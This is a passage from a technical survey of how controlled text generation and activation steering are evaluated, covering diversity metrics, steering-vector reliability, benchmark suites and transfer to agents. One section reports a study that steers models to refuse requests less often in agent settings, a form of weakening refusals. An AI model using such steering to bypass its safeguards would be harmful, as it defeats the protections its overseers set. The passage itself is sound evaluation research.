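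The correction does almost nothing for longer n-grams, though. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) extends it to n-grams by raising the vocabulary size to the power n. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 900 million possible pairs, and 100,000 random draws would produce about 99,994 different ones, so the adjusted distinct-2 is practically the same as the plain one. Entropy can have the opposite bias, favoring larger samples, because its maximum is the logarithm of the number of n-grams. Comparing equal numbers of outputs, cut to equal length, is safer. Where cutting would spoil the text, as with stories, *Diverse, not Short* (2025) ranks each output's diversity score among outputs with the same word count.

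All three measures also fail to detect paraphrase. "The film was dull" and "I nearly fell asleep" have no word in common, so they count as fully diverse even though they express the same opinion.

All three measures can also give nonsense a high score. *FreeCtrl* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of controlling GPT-2 medium. GeDi, the method that guides decoding with two opposite codes, had a distinct-2 of 88.9%, while the others ranged from 47.0% to 76.3%. But its perplexity was 134.1, more than twice the next highest. A diversity score is therefore hard to interpret without a fluency score.

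### Diversity within a signal and between signals

Entropy has the advantage that it splits exactly into two parts. For outputs Y and control signals C,

H(Y) = H(Y|C) + I(Y;C)

H(Y) is the entropy of all outputs pooled across signals. H(Y|C) is the average entropy of the outputs when the signal is fixed, so it measures diversity within a signal. I(Y;C) is the *mutual information*, or how much can be learned about the output from the signal, and it measures how much the outputs differ between signals.

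Suppose two systems write reviews that open with "I loved", "What a treat", "I hated" or "What a mess". Half of the requests ask for a positive review and half for a negative one. The first system uses all four openings equally often for both kinds of request. The second uses the two positive openings equally often for positive requests, and the two negative ones equally often for negative requests.

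| | All outputs pooled | Within a signal | Between signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Second system | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The signal has no effect on the first system and determines the tone of the second, but the two pools of openings are identical. Any measure computed on the pool therefore gives both systems the same score.

Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on news and tested it on three topics. Without any control, 34.3% of its texts were on the requested topic, about what choosing a topic at random would produce. With a written command in front of the text, the figure was 96.7%. Diversity, measured as the entropy of four-word runs, was 9.735 without control and 9.726 with it.

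In *Conditional Vendi Score*, Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection to pooled diversity scores for prompted systems, since different prompts produce different outputs even when the model adds no variety of its own. They split the Vendi score, which can be read as an effective number of different outputs, into two factors, one for variety within similar prompts and one for the link between prompt and output. The score is based on a measure of similarity between outputs, so it treats paraphrases as similar if that measure does. If any two openings count as either identical or entirely different, the first review system above scores 4 × 1 and the second 2 × 2. Jalali and colleagues want the first factor because they are interested in the model's own variety, but anyone testing control also needs the second factor.

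Mutual information does not measure whether the output changed in the requested way. A system that writes a negative review for every positive request, and the reverse, also gets 1 bit. So does a system whose reviews for positive and negative requests differ only in that one kind always starts with "Well". Mutual information can still rule out control, because if it is zero, the signal carries no information about the output and sensitivity must also be zero.

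The mutual information estimate also breaks down on long texts if the calculation treats each text as a separate category. Suppose there are two signals with 100 outputs each, and all 200 outputs are different. The pooled outputs have an entropy of log₂ 200 bits and the outputs for each signal have log₂ 100 bits, so the estimate is exactly 1 bit, even for a system that ignores the signal. Grouping the outputs into a few categories, such as openings or main arguments, avoids most of this problem. Shuffling the signal labels and repeating the calculation shows how large the estimate gets by chance.

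The context has to stay fixed too, as in a swap test, so the calculation should compare signals within each context before averaging.

### Reading accuracy and diversity together

A consistency score can mislead when read without a diversity measure. In *BoB*'s PersonaChat comparison, CMAML, a baseline that adapts to each persona from a few examples, scored much higher for consistency with the persona than a plain Transformer (6.96 compared with 1.20). But CMAML's distinct-2 was only 2.10%, compared with 17.80% for the Transformer, which suggests that CMAML relied on a few stock replies.

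Length is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If both systems had used the same number of different word pairs, CMAML's replies would have needed more than eight times as many pairs in total to produce it. Annotators also rated CMAML's replies the least informative of all six systems, although they found them more consistent than the Transformer's (0.24 against 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1).

Even without any control, a stock reply such as "I love my dog" will sometimes entail a persona fact, and a harmless stock reply will rarely contradict one. Low diversity doesn't prove that CMAML ignored the persona, because a system could choose sensibly among twenty stock replies. CMAML's delta perplexity of 5.2, hardly above the Transformer's 4.0, is another reason to doubt that it used the persona, but a swap test would be needed to settle the question.

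Improving accuracy can reduce diversity, but it doesn't always. In *KEST*, Feng, Yi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on a small labelled sample of film reviews. The F1 score for requested sentiment rose from 68.5 to 80.4, but the output became more repetitive, with the distinct score falling from 35.9 to 26.3 and Self-BLEU rising from 58.8 to 71.0. Clear sentiment doesn't require this much repetition, since real reviews from the same collection scored 96.2 for sentiment, with a distinct score of 48.3 and a Self-BLEU of 43.3. On news topics, fine-tuning the same model raised both control (from 52.2 to 83.1) and the distinct score (from 46.9 to 54.9).

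### What stronger control does to diversity

Under weighted decoding, a high strength concentrates the probability on a few words, as it did with "lovely" in the soup example. FreeCtrl shows a similar effect inside the network. It finds vectors in GPT-2's feedforward layers that make words such as "election" or "champion" more likely, and increases their weight. These are the results for topic control with two constant weights and with FreeCtrl's usual method, which adjusts the weight at every token:

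| Weight | Control accuracy | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.0% | 15.7 | 59.2% |
| 1.5 | 93.4% | 39.9 | 46.2% |
| Adjusted at every token | 96.5% | 28.9 | 61.3% |

Tripling the constant weight raised accuracy by twelve points but lowered distinct-2 by thirteen points. Adjusting the weight during generation avoided this drop in diversity, because the program switches the control off once the text is sufficiently on topic. At a weight of 5, the vectors for politics produced "a state of state mind is a state of state".

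The adjusted version still produced less varied text than most of its competitors, so Feng, Zhou and colleagues raised the sampling temperature. This raised the average of distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 from 55.2% to 71.2%. Topic accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.1%, but perplexity rose from 27.2 to 39.3.

The FreeCtrl paper concludes that its method can reach the highest diversity while keeping its control. The comparison is unfair. The three competing methods have the same scores as before, so only FreeCtrl got the higher temperature, and GeDi, whose average was 76.5%, is missing from the table. FreeCtrl also discards outputs that don't score high enough on the attribute, so its accuracy may have stayed steady because it discarded more texts at the higher temperature, not because its control was equally good.

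A newer paper, *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026), compares its own model, STAR-LDM, with DExperts at varying control strengths. STAR-LDM is based on GPT-2 Large. Before writing, it refines random noise over 50 steps into a plan, a vector representing the meaning of the coming text. At each step, a small classifier pushes the plan towards the requested attribute. The model then writes the text from the finished plan. DExperts instead changes the probabilities of individual tokens.

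Lovelace and colleagues tested sentiment and toxicity control with 1,000 neutral prompts each. They generated ten continuations per prompt and measured the share of three-word sequences in each set of ten that were distinct. Because all ten continuations share a prompt and a control signal, this measures diversity within a signal. Across the control strengths tested, STAR-LDM controlled the output better and produced more diverse text than DExperts. At a strength of 5, it greatly reduced toxicity, and its output remained about as varied as the uncontrolled model's.

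STAR-LDM's higher diversity could plausibly come from controlling the plan instead of the words, since many different sentences can express the same plan. But part of the advantage may come from the generator. Even without attribute control, STAR-LDM scored 45.3 for diversity on ordinary web text, compared with 41.8 for GPT-2 Large. A more informative comparison would measure how much diversity each method loses relative to its own uncontrolled generator.

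### Why a higher temperature is not better control

Temperature changes how evenly a program samples from the generator's predictions. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which a token with probability p gets the new probability

p^(1/t) / Σ p^(1/t)

with the sum running over all tokens. A temperature t above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and as t grows, every token becomes equally likely.

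Suppose the next word can be "lovely", "served" or "awful". Their probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 with the positive signal, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 with the negative signal. The two signals occur equally often.

| | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "lovely", positive signal | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Probability of "lovely", negative signal | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Entropy of all outputs pooled | 1.37 bits | 1.53 bits |
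| Entropy within a signal | 0.92 bits | 1.39 bits |
| Information between signals | 0.45 bits | 0.14 bits |

Pooled diversity goes up, but all of the increase comes from randomness within each signal. The signal's effect on "lovely" falls from 0.70 to 0.38.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) considers a model that first samples a short statement of what to say, called the intent, and then a response. It argues that as the sampling temperature of the response goes to infinity, the response becomes independent of the intent. The response would also become independent of a control signal, because every token is then equally likely regardless of the signal.

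Between the extremes, raising the temperature can make the signal's effect more or less visible. If "served" has a probability of 0.5 under both signals and "lovely" has 0.4 under one and 0.1 under the other, sampling at a temperature near zero always produces "served", and the signal has no visible effect. At a temperature of 1, the difference appears. A higher temperature may therefore reveal control that was already in the probabilities, but a higher diversity score can't show that this has happened.

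A higher temperature doesn't guarantee more diversity. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves with a toy language model that raising the temperature of each token can lower the entropy of whole texts. For example, if one first word has a probability of 0.99 and leads to 1,024 equally likely endings, and the other leads to only one, the entropy is about 10 bits. At a very high temperature, the model picks the other word almost half the time, and the entropy drops to about 6 bits.

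### What to report

A swap test supplies the necessary data if it generates several outputs, for example ten, for every combination of context and signal. Three results are worth reporting with control accuracy and fluency:

- **Diversity per signal.** Compute it separately for each context and signal, then average over contexts. One signal may produce stock replies while the other doesn't, and an overall average would hide this.
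- **Similarity across signals for the same context.** Compare it with the similarity of outputs that share both context and signal. In the first review system, two outputs have the same opening 25% of the time, whether or not their signals match. In the second, it is 50% with the same signal and 0% with different ones.
- **An uncontrolled baseline.** Run the generator without the controller at the same temperature, with the same output length, number of outputs and sampling rules. A penalty on repeated words, which Lovelace and colleagues used, raises diversity by itself.

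Outputs for different signals can be very similar even when control works well. "The film was great" and "The film was dull" differ only in the word that the signal should change. If sensitivity is high, such similarity suggests few side effects. If sensitivity is near zero and outputs for different signals are as similar as outputs for the same signal, the generator is probably ignoring the signal. If sensitivity is near zero but outputs differ more across signals than within them, this indicates that the signal is changing something other than the requested attribute.

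An uncontrolled generator writes both positive and negative text, so even an ideal controller loses some diversity when it writes only positive text. In the second review system, that loss is 1 bit. The best baseline is therefore the diversity of the uncontrolled outputs that happen to be positive, cut down to the same number as the controlled outputs. These are samples from the distribution that Khalifa and colleagues identified as closest to the original generator among those that produce only positive text, so a controller whose outputs are much less diverse is removing more than the request requires.

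## Testing on other inputs, languages and samples of auxiliary data

Sensitivity is an average over contexts, so it can be positive even when a controller does the opposite of what its user wants on some inputs. Suppose a steering vector raises the log-odds of the requested answer by 3 on 60 of 100 questions and lowers them by 1 on the other 40. Its average gain is 1.4, the same as that of a vector that raises the log-odds by 1.4 on every question, but the second vector is much more reliable.

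Only a score for each input reveals the difference. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Their score for a question at control strength λ is

m(λ) = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

which is the log-odds between the two answers. They measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. *Steerability* is the slope of that line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, it is

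steerability = Σ λ · m(λ) / Σ λ²

With only the strengths −1, 0 and 1, a question that scores −2, 0 and 1 has a slope of (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. A question that scores 1, 0.5 and −1 has a slope of −1, so the vector moves its score in the wrong direction. The average of the two slopes, 0.25, is also the slope of the average scores. A set of questions can therefore have a positive slope overall even if many of its questions have negative slopes.

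The share of inputs that reverse also needs a baseline. A direction unrelated to the behaviour should reverse about half of the inputs on average, because if a random direction raises the score on one input, the opposite direction is equally likely to be drawn and will usually lower it.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to study these reversals across a broad range of behaviours. They built vectors for 40 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, then tested them on new questions from the same datasets, which covered personality traits, political and religious views, sycophancy and other behaviours. Every behaviour had some inputs with a negative slope, and for several, almost half of the inputs did.

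The format of the answers explained much of the variation between inputs for some datasets, while for others most of it remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether "A" or "B" showed the behaviour, but some vectors still worked much better when the wanted answer was "A", and others when it was "B". The same happened with "Yes" and "No". Balanced auxiliary data can keep a letter out of the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally to the vector whichever letter is the wanted answer.

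Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly still worked on the datasets where it had worked well before, though steerability was lower on average. The rank correlation between steerability with the original prompts and with the changed ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The datasets also ranked similarly for the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts. This suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model, though the comparison covers only two models.

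To measure how well a vector carried over, they divided its slope in the new setting by the slope of a vector built in that setting. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, though the correlation between this ratio and the difference in unsteered behaviour was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The pattern is still a problem for developers, who usually want a vector for behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

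### Predicting reliability from the examples

A developer would like to know whether a steering vector is likely to be reliable before running a large test. Braun (2025) looked for warning signs in the activations used to build the vector in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The thesis covers 36 of these behaviour datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 questions.

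The first sign is how well the examples agree. Each pair of examples gives one difference between activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3). Each has length 5, and their average, (4, 0), has length 4. The cosine similarity between the average and each difference is 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The differences (1, 4.9) and (1, −4.9) are about as long, but they mostly cancel, so their average is (1, 0) and its cosine similarity with each of them is about 0.2.

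Cancellation also makes the average difference shorter than the individual differences. A single difference is 1.25 times as long as the average in the first example and 5 times as long in the second. In Braun's data, the ratio was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to a mean cosine similarity between each difference and the average of about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

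The second sign is how well the steering direction separates the two classes of examples. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two class averages and computed

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √[(variance of positives + variance of negatives) / 2]

When the class averages are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class gives a d′ of 4, and the classes almost don't overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1. If both classes follow a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the averages would then misclassify 31% of the examples.

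Agreement and separation both had statistically significant rank correlations with a dataset's steerability rank, average effect and share of reversed inputs. These correlations are across datasets, so they help predict which behaviours will be hard to steer but not which inputs will reverse. Braun also points out that they don't establish a cause.

Separation should be measured along the steering direction itself. When Braun trained logistic regression classifiers on the same activations, the two classes barely overlapped, even for the least steerable datasets. This lack of overlap is weak evidence about the behaviour, because each dataset had 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions, and a linear classifier can almost always separate that few training points in that many dimensions, whatever their labels.

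### Changing the prompts that build the vector

Poor agreement might occur because the example prompts don't bring out the behaviour well, so Braun compared seven ways of writing them. The standard version is a question followed by either the answer that shows the behaviour or the opposite answer. The other six use an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, with or without the answer at the end.

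The resulting vectors were often very different. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet all seven types had a positive average effect, none was consistently best, and the same datasets tended to be easy or hard for all of them. Depending on the prompt type, the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test inputs. On individual datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

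Effects on individual inputs were much less consistent across prompt types. The per-input effects of vectors built with five worked examples even correlated negatively with those of many other vectors. Two vectors with similar average effects can therefore fail on different inputs, and a developer who switches prompt types may remove reversals on some inputs but introduce them on others.

Adding instructions made the example differences agree more. For most datasets, vectors from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs. This is partly because every pair in a dataset uses the same two instructions, which contribute a similar difference each time. Despite this stability, the vectors were no more reliable at steering. Low agreement is thus a useful warning sign within one prompt type, but a developer can't improve a vector just by choosing prompts that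 raise agreement.

With the standard prompts, about 150 pairs were enough for most datasets to reach a similarity of 0.95 with the 500-pair vector. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which slightly inflates the similarity. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a short version of this work, that with only 5 to 30 pairs, vectors from the same prompt type varied so much that they hid any differences between prompt types. These results all come from one model and multiple-choice questions, and the test questions used the standard format, which may have favoured the standard vectors.

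### Comparing 23 methods on the same concepts

SteerScope, the evaluation suite that Yang and colleagues introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, extends these tests to free text and to other kinds of controller. They used it to compare 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods include steering vectors, learned interventions, two forms of prompting and two forms of fine-tuning. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of responses to the same instructions, one with the concept and one without it, which gave 144 labelled texts.

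The scoring follows AxBench, an earlier benchmark with 500 steering targets. GPT-4o-mini rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept (C), addresses the instruction (I) and is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A fluent response that clearly expresses the concept but is only loosely related to the instruction scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, while one that ignores the instruction completely scores 0. In AxBench's own check, the judge's ratings agreed with people's about as well as different people's ratings agreed with one another, but both correlations were only moderate (0.58 and 0.57).

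AxBench measures only two side effects, on instruction following and fluency. SteerScope adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, bias, truthfulness and safety, and averages eleven measures into one figure. This figure differs from orthogonality, which compares the direction of a change with the requested direction. On the larger model, the figure was 0.12 for A-PSR, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that imitates a prompt, which means that the measures got worse by 12% of their range on average. A-PSR also raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the two-point scale.

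Yang and colleagues found that no activation steering method beat the main prompting baseline on both the concept and side effects. This result could depend on weighting all eleven measures equally, so they also tried a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of the draws for the small model and 99.9% for the large one, no competing method beat the prompt on both counts. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects could reach a different conclusion, and some methods beat prompting on some individual measures.

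Several steering methods got more of the concept into the text than prompting did, though with greater downsides, so the result also doesn't mean that prompting beat every steering method. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the small model but only 48% of the way through the large one. Some methods might do better at another layer.

### What shuffled labels reveal

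Adding any vector to the hidden state disturbs the text, and trying many strengths makes a good score by chance more likely. SteerScope therefore includes a vector that serves as a control. Yang and colleagues computed it as an ordinary difference of means, but split the training texts at random, so the labels were unrelated to the concept. They chose its strength in the same way as for the real vectors.

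On the English prompts of the language test, the control, a vector built from meaningless labels, raised the large model's overall score by 0.027 points. The real difference of means raised it by 0.346, so the labels mattered, at least on average. Spherical Steering, which rotates the hidden state instead of adding to it, raised the score by only 0.022, and AUSteer, which changes selected components of the state, lowered it by 0.012. With these settings, neither method did better than the control.

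Random groups of texts have similar averages, so a vector made from their difference tends to be short. As a control, it may therefore have less effect than the real vector at the same multiplier. Scaling it to the real vector's length makes the comparison stricter.

### Smaller and different samples of auxiliary data

A controller that works with one sample of auxiliary data may work less well with another sample of the same size. To test this, Yang and colleagues drew five samples of 24 labelled texts for each concept, rebuilt every controller from each sample, and tested them all on the same prompts. They chose each method's strength once, using the full data. These are results for the small model, where the variation is the standard deviation between samples for one concept, averaged over concepts:

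| Method | Average gain in overall score | Variation between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.785 | 0.000 |
| A-PSR | 0.628 | 0.119 |
| LoReFT | 0.534 | 0.124 |
| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.092 |
| Difference of means | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.017 | 0.034 |

LoReFT learns changes to a small part of the hidden state, and HyperSteer uses a separate network to produce a vector from a description of the concept. Prompting does not vary with the sample of labelled texts because its instruction comes from the concept's description.

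The difference of means varied little between samples, as the last column shows, because it had little effect with any of them. Its variation was still larger than its average gain, and barely above the variation with shuffled labels. A-PSR varied three times as much in absolute terms, but that was only about a fifth of its gain.

*Sample efficiency*, SteerScope's other measure of data dependence, has a similar weakness. It is the gain from a reduced training set divided by the gain from all 144 texts. HyperSteer and the difference of means kept a relatively large share of their gains with only a few texts, while A-PSR and LoRA needed more texts to approach their full gains. However, a method with a small full gain can keep a large share of it and still be weak. With 24 texts on the large model, A-PSR gained 0.914 points and the difference of means 0.209, so A-PSR was more than four times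 as effective despite being less efficient by this measure.

### Four other languages

The language test applied controllers built from English data to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It covered 50 concepts, with 20 translated instructions each. For every language, Yang and colleagues subtracted the unsteered model's score from the steered model's, then computed

retention = average gain in the four other languages / gain in English

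A value of 1 means that the whole effect carried over. For the difference of means on the small model, the overall score rose by 0.219 in English and by 0.101 in the other languages, so retention was 0.101 / 0.219 = 0.46. FLAS, a learned method that moves the hidden state in several steps, had almost the same retention of 0.43, but for a different reason:

| Method, small model | Concept gain: English | Other languages | Loss in instruction following: English | Other languages | Retention |
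|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 1.029 | 0.111 | 0.197 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 1.339 | 0.484 | 0.585 | 0.92 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.309 | 0.265 | 0.606 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.465 | 0.671 | 0.572 | 0.43 |

The difference of means added about as much of the concept in the other languages as in English, but the responses strayed much further from the instructions and became less fluent. FLAS lost more than half of its effect on the concept, though it harmed instruction following slightly less. One possible reason is that the difference of means adds the same fixed vector in every language, whereas FLAS computes its change from the current hidden state and may handle unfamiliar states badly. A developer would need to fix a different problem in each case, and couldn't identify it from the retention figure alone.

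Of the 13 methods with a large enough gain in English, 11 lost more instruction following in the other languages than in English. Whether a response keeps the concept in another language is therefore a poor guide to how well it still follows the instruction.

On the large model, retention was 0.88 for the difference of means and 0.70 for FLAS. FLAS now kept most of its concept gain (1.011, down from 1.150) but lost more instruction following in the other languages, so the diagnosis from the small model would have been wrong for the large one.

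A weak method can also have a retention above 1. On the large model, a linear probe, which steers along the direction learned by a classifier, had the highest retention, at 1.23, because its gain rose from 0.212 to 0.260 in the other languages. A-PSR had a retention of 0.96, but its gain in those languages was 1.134, more than four times the probe's.

Subtracting the unsteered score removes a constant scoring difference between languages, such as when a judge rates all Korean text half a point lower. It doesn't help if the judge misses more of the concept in Korean, because that reduces the measured gain. Human labels in each language would show how much of a drop in retention comes from the judge.

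### One strength for every prompt

A deployed controller usually has to work at a strength that somebody chose beforehand. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, imposed this condition on four steering methods. They chose one strength per model and method on separate calibration data and kept it for all later tests. A method then had to pass three checks, or gates:

- **Control.** The average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the variance of the change in probability across inputs must not exceed 0.02.
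- **General ability.** Accuracy on unrelated tests must not fall by more than 0.02.
- **Robustness.** Under the worst of several changes to the prompt, the target answer must keep at least 80% of its original probability.

A vector can meet even the strict limit on variance and still lower the probability on some inputs. A variance of 0.02 is a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the average gain is 0.15 and the gains are normally distributed, a vector that just passes would lower the probability on about 14% of inputs.

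The changes to the prompt included adding a role, renaming the options from letters to numbers, translating the question into Chinese, and encoding it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from 5%, 10% or 15% of the examples. Their main table covers one behaviour, with two methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the control gate, four passed the ability gate, and one passed the robustness gate. Ding and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting development data, so the number that pass depends partly on their judgement.

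Gemma-7B with a difference-of-means vector was the only combination to pass the robustness test, but the result is misleading. It gave the target answer a probability of 0.58 with ordinary prompts and 0.48 with Base64, and passed because it kept 83% of the original probability. The same method on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed, although both of its scores were higher than Gemma-7B's. With two options, guessing gives 0.5, so any method that starts at 0.625 or lower passes even if the change reduces the model to guessing.

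In the stress results, the scores under Base64 were between 0.46 and 0.51 for both behaviours and all four models. The simplest explanation is that the models couldn't read the encoded questions, in which case the scores are not evidence about the vectors. SteerScope's retention measure has the advantage of comparing steered and unsteered scores in the same format, which would settle this.

The role and the renamed options are more informative because they leave the question readable. Their effects ranged from a drop of 0.15 to a rise of 0.13, depending on the model and method. Here too, some of the change may come from the new prompt rather than from a change in the vector's effect.

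### From chat to agents

Developers often tune a vector in ordinary chat and then use it in an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps and calls software tools. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether the effect carries over. The agents alternated between written reasoning and calls to dummy tools, and the vectors made models refuse requests either more often or less often. An obvious summary is the ratio

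T = effect of steering in the agent / effect of steering in chat

This ratio depends heavily on the strength. Suppose the effect follows the curve λ⁴ / (λ⁴ + h⁴), where λ is the strength and h is the strength that produces half the maximum effect. Suppose also that h is 10 in chat and 5 in the agent. At a strength of 5, the effect is 0.06 in chat and 0.50 in the agent, so T is 8.5. At a strength of 20, the effects are 0.94 and 0.996, so T is 1.06. The agent therefore appears to amplify the same vector's effect 8.5 times at one strength and hardly at all at the other.

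Pinto found this pattern in real models. In all five cases suitable for the analysis, T was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. The shift in half-effect strength is a better summary, because it uses the whole curve. Here are three of these cases, all with vectors that increased refusals:

| Model | Half-effect strength in chat | In the agent | T, from weaker to stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
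| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 10.05 to 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 2.01 to 0.91 |

Llama's half-effect strength was about 21% higher in the agent, and Qwen2.5-7B's was about 37% lower. Yet when T was measured at a single strength for each model, the two values were almost equal, at 1.00 and 1.04. For Qwen2.5-3B, the half-effect strengths were too close to show a clear shift. Strength is on a different scale for each model, so only the percentages can be compared across models.

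A shift in h doesn't fully explain the difference between the agent and chat curves. In the invented example, T never drops below 1, because the agent's curve is always above the chat curve. The real curves must therefore also differ in shape or height, and Pinto's tests reject a pure shift. The result for Llama is also less certain than the table suggests, because its margin of error includes zero when the analysis leaves out the highest strengths.

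Very strong steering can produce a false shift in the estimated strength an agent needs. For OLMo-2-7B, the effect in the agent rose almost to its maximum, then vanished as the text became incoherent. The fitted curve put the half-effect point beyond this collapse, which implied that the agent needed over 20 units more strength. Judged by where the measured effect first reached one half, the agent needed about 3.6 units less. Pinto excluded this case.

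Pinto also tried to predict the shift for new models, but the prediction failed, so for now a developer has to measure the strength curve in the agent itself. The experiment used only dummy tools, and the chat prompt had one instruction that the agent prompt lacked, so the size of the shift may differ in a real product.

### A procedure for testing generalisation

1. **Hold out whole types of input.** Set aside complete topics, answer formats, languages or kinds of task, because a random split puts every type in both the training and the test data. Choose the strength on the remaining types and don't change it for the main result. A second test at several strengths can then show whether a poor result comes from the strength or from the controller.
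2. **Run the uncontrolled generator on every type.** Compute the gain within each type before comparing types, and report the attribute, instruction following and fluency separately. If the uncontrolled generator can't do the task in the new format, leave that format out.
3. **Resample the auxiliary data.** Rebuild the controller from at least five samples of the intended size, and from some smaller ones, with the same test inputs and strength. Report the average gain next to the variation between samples.
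4. **Include a shuffled-label control.** For paired examples, decide at random which text in each pair counts as positive. Build several such controllers and choose their strength in the same way as for the real one. For steering vectors, also scale them to the same length as the real vector. A controller that does no better than these has learned nothing useful from the labels.
5. **Report the share of inputs that reverse.** Give it for each type of input, alongside the average gain and the share for the shuffled-label controllers. With 200 inputs and a share of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points.

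The last step needs care when the output is sampled text, because chance can produce an apparent reversal. Suppose control raises the probability of positive text on one input from 40% to 60%. With one output from each condition, there is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that the uncontrolled text is positive and the controlled text isn't. With 50 outputs from each, the chance of getting more positive texts without control than with it falls to about 2%. For short answers, comparing token probabilities avoids sampling noise.
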